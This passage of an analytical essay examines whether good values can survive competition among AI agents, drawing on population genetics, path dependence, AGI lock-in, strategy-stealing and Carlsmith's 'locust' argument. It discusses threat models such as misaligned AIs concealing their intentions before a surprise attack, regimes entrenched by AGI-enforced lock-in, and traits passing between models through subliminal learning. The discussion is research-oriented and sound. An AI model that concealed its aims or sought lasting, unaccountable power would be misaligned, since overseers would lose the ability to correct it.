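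Individuals could take precautions against changes in their own values. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests "safety pacts", in which people who modify their minds authorise someone they trust, perhaps a copy of themselves, to reverse any change they would not have approved beforehand. A pact could keep one person's tastes from drifting, but it wouldn't stop others with different tastes from growing richer.

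Private wealth also doesn't solve the public-goods problem. Bostrom imagines people agreeing that they would have been better off with a conservation fund for eudaemonic life. Hanson's tickets don't provide one, because each ticket protects only its owner. A common fund would need compulsory contributions or unusual generosity.

### Putting welfare during the transition first

Someone who expects human wealth and influence to dwindle eventually may prefer to spend on benefits that later selection can't undo. If a payment spares a displaced worker five years of poverty, those years were better whatever happens a century later. The same is true of sparing a digital mind pain, if digital minds can feel pain.

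Suppose the same money could either relieve suffering now, worth 30 units of welfare, or pay for a reform worth one unit a year. If competition has a 5 percent chance of undoing the reform each year, it lasts 20 years on average and is worth 20 units, so relief is the better choice. But if the reform also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting a million years, that chance alone is worth about 1,000 units. Someone who puts relief first because the long run is hard to influence must therefore believe that a lasting effect is almost impossible, or give little weight to the distant future.

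Another argument for relief doesn't depend on forecasts. People who lose their livelihoods so that others can profit from AI have a claim to compensation now. Someone who thinks long-run reform is worth more in total can still accept this obligation.

Supporting displaced humans would be expensive today but could become cheap. Paying $10,000 a year to eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, about two-thirds of current world output. If output grew a hundredfold, the same payments would take less than 1 percent of it. Whether anyone would pay is a political question, and Kulveit and his co-authors give reasons to settle it while governments still need their citizens.

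Nobody knows whether current AIs can suffer, so precautions that take little effort make the most sense. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. It also promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If the models can suffer, ending an abusive conversation early benefits them, and nothing that happens later can undo that. But Anthropic could fail to keep its promise to preserve the parameters if it lost out to its competitors.

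Some improvements in welfare might survive competition without protection. Kulveit and colleagues note that natural selection often promotes animals' wellbeing indirectly, because healthy and well-fed animals reproduce more successfully. If contented digital minds worked better, their owners would have a reason to keep them contented. But rest or play that reduced output would need a rule to protect it.

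Guaranteed support for digital minds would also have to include limits on copying. Bostrom expects any such scheme to go bankrupt without them. A fund that pays out $1 billion a year can give 100,000 minds $10,000 each. If the population doubled ten times, more than 100 million minds would share the money and get less than $10 each. The lineages that copied themselves most would also collect most of the money, so the fund would be financing the population growth that shrank each mind's share. To prevent this, someone would have to decide who may make copies and be able to enforce the decision.

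## Whether starting conditions leave a lasting mark

Guaranteed support and limits on copying need someone to enforce them year after year. A less demanding hope, like John Adams's for America's first institutions, is to choose good starting conditions and then leave selection alone. Whether this could work for AI agents depends on how long a population's early make-up keeps affecting it. Biologists and economists have studied that question using equations, experiments on bacteria and the history of the typewriter.

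### Founder effects

In 1775 a typhoon struck Pingelap, a Pacific atoll, and left only about 20 people alive. Roughly one in ten islanders today is completely colour-blind, compared with about one person in 30,000 elsewhere, probably because one of the survivors carried the gene. Biologists call this a founder effect, in which the few individuals who start a population have a lasting influence on its make-up. The gene became common by chance, not because it was useful, when a handful of families became the ancestors of the later islanders.

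The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance that a type will eventually take over a whole population. For haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, as bacteria do, it is

u = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here N is the size of the population, p is the type's starting share, and s is its advantage per generation, so s = 0.01 means it leaves 1 percent more offspring than its rivals. If s is zero, u equals p. The table gives the type's chance of taking over a population of 1,000.

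| Advantage per generation | Starts at 1% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 21% | 73% |
| 1% | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 86% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

In the top row, the starting share decides everything. In the bottom row it hardly matters, unless the type starts out very rare.

Population size matters as much as the advantage, because the formula depends on N multiplied by s. In a population of a million, a type that starts at 10 percent is almost certain to take over with an advantage of only 0.1 percent. With no advantage, chance moves its share by about 0.03 percentage points per generation. So in a very large population, the founders' influence on a trait fades quickly if the trait affects success but otherwise lasts a very long time.

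The population size, N, depends on what people select. If businesses choose among ten families of models and then run millions of copies of whichever they prefer, N is closer to ten than to the number of agents. A family that starts as one of the ten and has a 10 percent advantage per generation then has only about a 21 percent chance of taking over, so luck in the early years could matter a lot in a market this concentrated.

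New types also need luck to spread. In a large population, a single copy with a 1 percent advantage has about a 2 percent chance of taking over, and otherwise it dies out, usually within a few generations. Kimura notes that once an advantageous type has enough members, selection will almost certainly spread it through the whole population. So helping a good type of agent get past its first few copies could make a lasting difference, provided the type has an advantage.

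The advantage also has to be fairly steady. Suppose it averages 1 percent but typically swings about 30 percentage points either way from one generation to the next. Kimura's calculation then gives a type that starts at 1 percent of a huge population only about a 3 percent chance of taking over. If customers want something different every time a new model comes out, which agents win could depend more on timing than on merit.

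### Pólya's urn

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple process in which early luck has permanent effects. An urn contains ten red balls and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The expected share of red after one draw is

(10/11)(11/12) + (1/11)(10/12) = 10/11

which is the same as before the draw. The same is true of every later draw, so the expected final share of red is also 10/11. Blue ends up in the majority only about once in a thousand tries.

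If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. The first few draws largely settle the result, because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. After a thousand draws the mix is nearly fixed, even though neither colour was better. This is called path dependence, which means that early events, even small ones, affect the final outcome.

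Now suppose blue has an advantage, with each blue draw adding three balls and each red draw adding two. According to a theorem in *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023), blue's share then tends to 100 percent with certainty, as long as the urn starts with at least one blue ball.

Red's head start only delays blue's catching up. If both colours grow at their average rates, blue catches up at about 1,000 balls of each, after the urn has doubled in size about seven and a half times. If red had started with 1,000 balls, blue would catch up at about a billion of each, after 21 doublings. A head start a hundred times as large makes the delay less than three times as long. In Hanson's em economy, which doubles every month, 21 doublings take less than two years.

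Early advantages therefore last only where selection between the options is weak. But selection doesn't have to start out weak or stay weak forever. Suppose blue loses its bonus when it catches up, and both colours add two balls from then on. Blue's expected share then stays at one half. A temporary advantage can have a permanent effect if it ends before the favoured option takes over.

Being common can also be an advantage in itself. Suppose the odds of drawing each colour depend on the square of its number of balls, so that ten red balls against one blue give odds of 100 to 1. Blue still adds three balls per draw and red two, but red now extends its lead, on average, whenever it has more than one and a half times as many balls as blue. The economist W. Brian Arthur used urns with this kind of feedback in the 1980s to explain how one technology could beat another through early luck. Selection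 in such a market can be very strong, but it favours whichever option got ahead first.

### Replaying evolution

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose, where it grows a hundredfold in between six and seven generations. They freeze samples every 500 generations so they can revive the ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. By 50,000 generations the bacteria were growing about 70 percent faster than the original strain, and the populations had improved along very similar curves.

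Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues tested the influence of history more directly in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995). They grew bacteria with different histories on maltose, another sugar. After 1,000 generations, the populations had reached similar fitness regardless of their past. But the size of their cells, which had little to do with fitness, depended more on history and chance. Both results match what the equations predict.

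The flasks in Lenski's experiment contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat it. None of the other eleven did so in the tens of thousands of generations that followed. Zachary Blount, a member of Lenski's laboratory, revived frozen samples of the successful population and let them evolve again. Only bacteria from generation 20,000 or later regained the ability, so an earlier mutation had probably made the ability easier to evolve.

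Such innovations depend on luck because selection can't favour a first step that has no benefit yet. *The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* (Whitehead, Wilke and colleagues, 2008) models a trait that needs two mutations, the first of which is useless alone. In a population of 10,000, a useless mutation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over. But cells sometimes make mistakes when building proteins, so a cell with only the first mutation may produce a few proteins with both changes. The paper finds that if these proteins are valuable enough, selection favours the first mutation before the second occurs.

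A later experiment made the citrate result look less like a historical accident. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions that strongly favored cells able to eat citrate, and mutants with that ability appeared within about 100 generations. The ability was rare in Lenski's flasks partly because selection for it was weak there.

Palaeontologists have had the same argument about the history of animals. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought that different animals would survive and that nothing like humans would appear. Simon Conway Morris disagreed, arguing in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces the same designs and that something like humans was close to inevitable. Octopuses and vertebrates,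 for example, evolved eyes with lenses independently.

The eye provides evidence for both of them. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot. In octopuses the fibres run behind the retina, so there is no blind spot. Selection for good vision led both groups to a lens and a retina, but the wiring still reflects where each started. The blind spot does little harm, and no series of small improvements leads from one arrangement to the other. Conway Morris's examples are also all successes. A technological species has evolved only once on Earth, so nobody can tell from the record whether it was likely.

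Engineers are less constrained than evolution because they can replace a bad design without passing through worse ones. Accidents of early AI design should therefore be easier to remove than the blind spot in the vertebrate eye, if people want to remove them.

### The keyboard

The best-known case of path dependence in economics is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from Remington's typewriters of the 1870s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them. Hardly anyone switched to the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, even though, according to US Navy tests that David cited, retraining typists to use it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

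Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy's tests, which Dvorak himself may have directed. A more careful government study in 1956 found no reason to retrain typists, and later research suggested that Dvorak's layout was at most a few percent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that markets rarely stay with a much worse product for long, because someone could make money by paying for the change.

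Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours and the new layout saves 5 percent of two hours' typing a day. That is six minutes a day, so the typist needs 1,000 working days, or about four years, to get the time back. Staying with QWERTY is sensible on these numbers. Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that the harm was small, but David was still right that history determined the layout. QWERTY is another early accident that lasted because the alternative was hardly better.

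Technical standards for AI agents, such as rules for how they identify themselves or pay one another, will also attract users because others already use them. But an agent could learn a new standard from its documentation in minutes, whereas a typist switching keyboard layouts has to retrain her fingers. Standards that only agents use might therefore be quite easy to replace, while those written into contracts, laws and other companies' software would be harder to change.

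Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about profit is less reassuring when a standard mostly benefits people other than the buyer and seller, as one that makes agents easier to trace after an accident would. No company could collect enough of that benefit to pay for a switch, so a bad early standard could survive even if a better one were worth much more to the world.

### What an AI developer could pass on

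Developers give their models a character. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models using a published constitution that describes how it wants them to behave. Later models may inherit parts of such a character without anyone intending it, because they learn partly from text that earlier models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too. This generally worked only when both models came from the same base model, so a trait passed on this way might not survive a switch to a different model family.

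A model's tone, or its opinions on subjects that customers seldom raise, could last for many generations because nobody gains by changing them. Traits that cost money are less likely to last. The law-abiding debt collectors lost their majority even though they started out as 99 of the 100 agents.

So giving the first agents good values isn't enough. Honesty or concern for outsiders would last if it helped agents spread, or at least didn't hinder them. Otherwise someone would have to keep restoring it. The early choices that matter most may therefore be about institutions, because institutions can change which traits help agents spread. This brings people who only wanted to shape the starting conditions much closer to Bostrom's plan to change the fitness function.

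### Constitutions that enforce themselves

Institutions change too, because officials die, lose interest or reinterpret the rules. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They call a feature of the world "locked in" once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has become much narrower.

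Suppose a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution in detail and to want to enforce it, then stores copies of the AGI in many places. Police and military machines obey this AGI and prevent anyone from building machines that don't. When a new kind of case arises, officials start up an untouched copy and ask for its opinion. They can also use it to check whether working versions have drifted from it. Assadi similarly suggests restoring an earlier state of any AGI whose goals have changed.

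Storing the original accurately is the easy part. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of damage, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and the majority of five about once in 100,000.

Keeping the same judgment is harder. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that several AGIs with slightly different backgrounds could vote, which would cancel out random changes in their values. But copies of one mind share its mistakes, so they could all misunderstand the constitution in the same way, or be misled by the same argument, and vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Finnveden and his co-authors think a cautious institution could keep its AGIs away from confusing questions and, in the extreme case, stop philosophy and technological progress altogether.

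The plan also requires AGIs that reliably pursue the goals their makers intended, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that enough time and effort would solve this problem. They claim that such stability is feasible but don't predict that it will happen. They are especially confident that it could last millions of years on Earth, and they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens.

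Holden Karnofsky had earlier argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could make some societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, published on Cold Takes, he called the stability claim one of the weakest points in his case and described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* fills in many of the missing details, but it still relies on argument about machines that don't exist.

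The paper's main scenario also assumes that one institution dominates the world's economy and armed forces. That institution would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, so it would already have stopped the competition. Finnveden and his co-authors think less dominance might be enough if AIs could pursue any values equally well, so that no values had a competitive advantage. This resembles the "strategy-stealing" argument, in which agents with different values copy one another's best methods of gaining power.

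### Do early choices wash out?

A common objection to trying to improve the distant future is that the effects of present choices will fade. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, replies that the causes of past change may stop operating. Rulers died and could not control what their successors believed, new inventions upset the balance of power, and foreigners invaded. Without such disruptions, society could settle into a lasting state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually comes to rest in one slot.

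MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime could last indefinitely. A ruler could also design citizens who sincerely approved of the government, and would then not need to spy on them.

Long life might matter less than this suggests. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than ageing. Loyal copies would remove some of those reasons, such as coups, but a foreign army could still defeat Stalin's copies.

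A regime could gain permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of falling changes from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the government has a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total about 10,000 years, but it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has an 81 percent chance of never falling.

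The United States might be a benign example of starting conditions leaving a lasting mark. Its founders' liberal values have survived in modified form for more than two centuries. MacAskill suggests that if the country leads in superintelligence and builds those values into AGI-enforced institutions, its founders will have influenced the very distant future. But this requires the country to stay ahead at each stage, and so far its power has done at least as much as its constitution to preserve its values.

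Space could make an early division of resources permanent if owners of star systems can defend them easily. MacAskill estimates that launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies within reach would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. Nearly everything would then go to the groups that are most powerful at launch if star systems belong to whoever claims them first, or to the richest if governments auction them. *How to make the future better* adds that the energy within the solar system is about a billion times what reaches the Earth, so a country with a brief technological lead could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Countries would have to agree on a treaty about who may claim what before any of them gained that lead, and the treaty would preserve good values only if the owners' values also stayed the same.

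MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate, and much of it depends on AGI arriving and causing very rapid growth. Even a much smaller fraction would refute the strictest fatalism.

Later generations might also end up agreeing whatever their starting point, just as flight evolved more than once. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. People with better advisers and more time to think could grow further apart, because they would start from different values and trust different methods of reasoning. Similarly, two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

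Some of the agreement that exists came from pressure. The Mormon church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the American government threatened the church, whose president announced in 1890 that God now wanted the practice to end. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy. A founding value disappeared within a few generations because keeping it had put the church at serious risk.

Lasting institutions would preserve their founders' mistakes as well as their good ideas. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The founders of a society of copyable minds would also have to decide who gets a vote. If every copy had one, a small lineage that copied itself fast enough could soon win a majority and rewrite the constitution.

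## Whether good values can survive in competition

Founders would have less need for lasting institutions if good values could survive competition. The example of the debt collectors suggests they can't, since the winning agent won by ignoring the law. But those agents had to act on their values in every case they handled. Someone whose aims lie in the distant future can put off acting on them and meanwhile do whatever the strongest competitors do. If everyone can do this, competition can select for ability without also selecting for values.

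### Compete first, enjoy later

Shulman made this argument in 2012 about the settlement of space. He imagined two groups that start expanding at the same time in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they can race to the most distant galaxies within reach before they start creating such lives.

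The Eudaimonians' probes would need one extra instruction, to create good lives later. Every probe has to carry an AI, star maps and a huge store of technical knowledge, and Shulman guesses that the instruction would add about a billionth to this data. Since data is only a small part of a probe's mass, the instruction might slow the probe by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Meteorites and uneven gaps between stars would make far more difference.

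Shulman was responding to Hanson's model of the race for space. Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share if they held much of the frontier at the start, but he added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more general version of the argument in 2013. He argued that anyone who cares about the long-run future, whatever their motive, has reason to survive, gather resources and defend them. For example, a person who wants a universe of happy people won't use all their resources to make people happy today while a rival fills the universe with copies of himself. This challenges the common assumption that evolution favours selfishness.

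Christiano gives two reasons why evolution has not favoured patience so far. Animals don't plan backwards from distant goals, so only those with a direct urge to eat and breed did well. Humans can plan, but they can't pass on their values accurately. Their children form their own opinions, and a charitable foundation has to hire staff who never met its founder. Agents that could plan far ahead and build successors with the same values would escape both limits. Selection would then favour patience, and Christiano expects this to make the future more altruistic, because people's wishes for the distant future tend to resemble their stated moral views.

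Selection would still change the mix of values, though, because patience is itself a value. It would remove people who mainly want a good life for themselves soon. Those who reinvested everything and ended up with nearly all human wealth might be altruists saving for a great project or misers, and nobody could tell which until they started to spend.

Fanatics can be patient too. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, models the spread of values with the replicator equation,

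dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

where x is a group's share of the population, f is how fast it spreads, and f̄ is the average for everyone. Suppose that far-sighted altruists start at 1 percent and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The fanatics overtake the altruists after a little more than five periods. The altruists' share peaks at about 20 percent after eight periods and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps growing.

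Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than everyone else forever, and that altruists may reason better and find it easier to cooperate. But fanaticism has often spread quickly in frightened societies, and altruists hesitate to do anything drastic, a handicap that Christiano did not discuss. They hesitate because they worry about causing a disaster and know they might change their minds about what is good. People who care only about the next few years may not hesitate, and their decisions can still have effects for centuries.

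### How large a handicap good values can bear

Suppose that agents with good values hold 99 percent of all resources and that their wealth grows 1 percentage point a year more slowly than their rivals'. Their share would fall to half after about 460 years. The table shows what share they would keep with this difference in growth rates and with smaller ones.

| Handicap per year | Share left after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
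|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 0.4% | Almost nothing |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

If expansion ended after a century and everyone could then defend what they held, even the agents in the top row would keep nearly everything. Good values could therefore survive a disadvantage if the competition were short.

A disadvantage in speed is more dangerous than one in growth, because in space whoever arrives first takes everything. Suppose two civilisations set out at the same moment from stars that are d light years apart, and the slower one travels at a fraction k of the other's speed. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the slower civilisation can claim only a ball of space with radius

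r = d·k / (1 − k²)

before its rival surrounds it. If the stars are 10 light years apart and one side is 1 percent slower, the radius is about 500 light years, a tiny part of one galaxy. If it is slower by only a trillionth, the radius is 5 trillion light years. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach, so the two sides would split what remained almost equally.

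Shulman's conclusion therefore holds for a trillionth but not for 1 percent. It depends on how much speed a civilisation could gain by burning resources it would rather keep. He accepts that the Eudaimonians would have to burn some resources too. Early in the race, extra speed would increase the resources they could eventually turn into good lives. Near the end, few systems would be left to claim, so they could stop burning resources for speed. They would have used up some of the resources they wanted for good lives, but they would not lose the race.

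### Strategy-stealing

The same idea has a more formal version, named after the strategy-stealing argument in the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If she had one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow her strategy himself, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play.

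In 2019 Christiano applied this to power. His strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that would win the group about as much influence. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so this influence has to be flexible, meaning that they can decide later how to use it.

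Suppose that misaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent. An argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor divides the humans into 99 groups, each as strong as the AIs. If 100 equal contestants with equally good strategies compete for a fixed total, each can expect one hundredth of it, so humans should keep 99 percent. Christiano then listed eleven ways in which this could fail. The table gives the main ones as assumptions.

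| The argument assumes that humans | It fails if, for example |
|---|---|
| Can build AIs that serve their goals as capably as other AIs serve theirs | Developers know how to build capable AIs but not how to choose what they want |
| Are no easier to hurt | A rival threatens to release a plague that can't harm machines |
| Are no easier to talk out of their values | Simple ideologies persuade people more readily than subtle ones |
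| Can copy any threat | A group with 1 percent threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half |
| Can take the same risks | Rivals don't care whether a dangerous technology destroys the world |
| Cooperate as well as their rivals | AIs with simple, explicit goals can merge them into one plan |
| Invest as much in the future | Humans spend most of their wealth on living well now |

In the last row, if AIs with 1 percent of the wealth put all of it into future influence and humans put in a tenth of theirs, the AIs would supply 1 unit out of 10.9 and have about 9 percent of the influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time loss and notes that the majority could recover some of it by taxing savers. He considers the first row the most important.

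One reader objected with a story about a gunfighter who plans to copy his opponent's strategy, which turns out to be shooting first. Another replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exist, which need not be imitation, and that the gunfighter could have shot first himself. But humans can strike first only if they know there is a fight. If a small group of AIs hid its intentions and then attacked without warning, a majority living in the open could not match that strategy and could not count on keeping 99 percent.

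Christiano says the assumption isn't really true, but he treats it as a good enough approximation to start from, so that researchers can look for where it fails. He also points out that a large majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority instead.

### Values that are a handicap in themselves

In a public talk in July 2025, Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete, and tried to isolate the hardest form of the problem. He first set aside the question of jobs, because AIs could do all the world's work while human values still directed them. Someone who hires a guard to protect her children, for example, is using another person's labour to serve her own values. He also set aside the difficulty of giving AIs good goals, because engineers might solve it.

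The next problem is arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off than an available agreement would. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these, since all sides have a reason to want the agreement. He worries most about values that put their holders at a disadvantage even when the engineering is perfect and coordination takes no effort.

His main example is an agent that, like Shulman's Locusts, wants growth and consumption for their own sake. He imagines it burning most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An altruist and a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would both regret that waste, so they could agree to slow down. The locust wouldn't regret it, so it would gain nothing from such a deal. If it also enjoys building weapons, it would gain nothing from a deal to limit them either.

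Carlsmith also lists more familiar handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny. Good agents may also have fragile biological humans to protect, or spend effort making sure their successors share their values. They may stop to ask whether they are doing the right thing, while less reflective rivals press on.

Shulman's argument doesn't cover several of these, because postponement protects values about outcomes much better than values about conduct. The Eudaimonians can wait because they only want a certain outcome, but a promise not to lie applies now. An agent that lies for ten billion years has broken that promise, even if it plans to be honest afterwards.

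An audience member suggested that such handicaps might fall on bad agents too, since they also have things they refuse to do. Carlsmith accepted that he was picking whichever rival would do best against good values, and called this a reason for hope, since real competition may never produce the worst rival imaginable. Another questioner thought AI would develop more as markets do, where firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve people in proportion to their money, so if unconscious machines that wanted staples had most of the money, a perfectly efficient market would supply staples.

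In the most detailed reply to the published talk, a commenter thought it about 80 percent likely that whoever reaches resources in space first can defend them easily. Doing nothing about locusts would then lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average. But someone could accept that estimate and still think a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything is a good reason to act.

The same commenter saw two other threats as comparable to locusts. One is a race to launch probes, which would penalise anyone who wanted to think first. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would destroy whatever it reached. The commenter gave about a 40 percent chance that vacuum decay can be triggered. If it can, a group with very few resources could ruin everyone else's, even those of a group that held 99 percent of the universe.

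### How much control is worth it

If some values have a built-in advantage, Carlsmith thinks the only general remedy is to stop agents with those values from arising or growing strong. This could mean forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents, or enforcing limits on reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. He compares this to Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He wants people who favour such control to admit how frightening it is, since it could turn out stagnant or totalitarian.

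Whether control is worth the danger depends partly on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it might be less bleak than the word suggests, and he came to regret using it. Agents that settle galaxies would have to be extremely intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. Competition might also keep producing new forms of life instead of copies of one. He is more doubtful about pleasure and beauty. Cooperation would probably survive where it benefited those involved, but that gives no one a reason to be kind to the weak.

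Bostrom feared that competition would eliminate consciousness, and nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether he is right. Carlsmith concludes that completely unrestrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that the best futures would need much restraint, at least on locust-like values.

One questioner proposed banning only locusts, which would be less frightening than general control. But agents could cause trouble without being complete locusts. If valuing growth slightly more for its own sake brings a slight advantage, ordinary agents could become more like locusts in small steps, and a regulator would have to decide at which step to intervene.

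### Will values and competition come apart?

Shulman and Christiano both assume that agents can keep their values while they compete. But evolution often removes traits that have no present use, and Assadi suggests that goals could disappear the way whales and dolphins lost their feet. Even a goal that an agent didn't act on for millions of years might survive, though, because a dormant instruction in a probe uses almost no resources, while legs slow a swimming animal down. Error correction can also protect the instruction from random damage.

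The more serious disadvantage comes from having to check successors. An agent that wants its values to last has to test every new design before handing over power, while one that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip the tests. Suppose that wealth doubles with each generation of AI, and that careful agents take 102 days per generation, including two days of tests, while reckless ones take 100. If the careful agents start with 99 percent of all wealth, their share falls to half after about 93 years. Some reckless lineages would fail because of faults that the tests would have caught, so competition might favour a moderate amount of testing, but that amount need not be enough to preserve anyone's values.

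History offers some support for this. Many colonies broke away from the countries that founded them, yet those countries shaped the world more than countries that never risked founding any. One proponent of the argument thinks there is at least a 30 percent chance that competition will keep shaping values indefinitely. The essayist Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about preventing suffering, also doubts that future civilisations will preserve their goals.

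If competitive pressure changes AIs' values, then building an AI to compete for a long time and hand its gains to humanity won't work, because it will want something else by the time it wins. The same pressure would also change machines built to pursue a single goal, such as making paperclips. The proponent guesses that a future shaped by AIs whose values drift this way would be about a tenth as good as one under human control, and so recommends building AIs whose own flourishing people would be glad to see. This is close to Hanson's view of AIs as descendants, except that the proponent wants developers to choose the descendants carefully.

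### Letting machines compete while people think

Christiano worries that competition could change people before they have worked out what they want. In 2021 he proposed that AIs compete on people's behalf while people work this out. If Alice and Bob are rivals, each could have an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob would be free to think, argue and change slowly. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use what the AIs had won. Competition could continue in the meantime, which makes this easier than a worldwide pause.

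The plan requires AIs that are both aligned and able to compete, so it relies on strategy-stealing. Persuasion is another problem for the plan. People need to talk to one another in order to think well, but the same conversations let a rival manipulate them. Someone could refuse to hear anything that might be propaganda, but would then miss good arguments. Christiano doesn't expect anyone to completely separate useful conversation from manipulation.

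Timing is another difficulty. While neither knows who will win, Alice and Bob would both gladly promise to treat the loser well. But if they think slowly and their AIs compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything, and will then have less reason to promise. Christiano estimates that each year of delay in settling space loses only about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, people could spend a thousand years thinking and lose a millionth, provided nobody else set off in the meantime. He expects strong global coordination before anyone leaves.

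Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that competition also corrects mistakes. He argues that the habits of reasoning people rely on today came largely from the European Enlightenment and spread because societies that adopted them conquered others or lived better. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people often express beliefs to impress others or show loyalty. This resembles Hanson's worry about cultural drift, but it concerns the ability to think. A person whose AI kept her rich and safe whatever she believed could remain wrong forever, or ask the AI to make sure she never changed her mind.

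Dai guesses that bad deliberation will destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that about 10 percent will be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent to harder ones. He thinks competition might prevent half of the easier mistakes and few of the harder ones, which makes its benefit about 5 percent of the future's value. He sees little evidence that societies with secure property and a good standard of living get permanently worse at thinking. Dai replies that nobody can have direct evidence about the far future, and that he already sees standards of public argument getting worse.

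Even on Christiano's lower figures, the losses are large enough that he ranks the problem alongside AI alignment in importance, though he thinks it gets between a tenth and a hundredth of the investment. He would also deliberately keep some competition. For example, countries could compete to be good places to live, which would expose bad ideas without a war. He would consider temporarily limiting people's ability to commit permanently to a view, since someone who has just been persuaded of something foolish is poorly placed to decide to believe it forever.

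## The claim that AI should replace humanity

Shulman, Christiano and Carlsmith would all like good values to survive competition. A small number of researchers, investors and writers would accept a future with no human beings in it, and some would welcome one. Their view, called successionism, is that it is acceptable or desirable for AI to replace humanity. Most successionists also think this replacement is inevitable. They have different reasons for welcoming it, and only some of them care what the successor is like.

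### Five advocates

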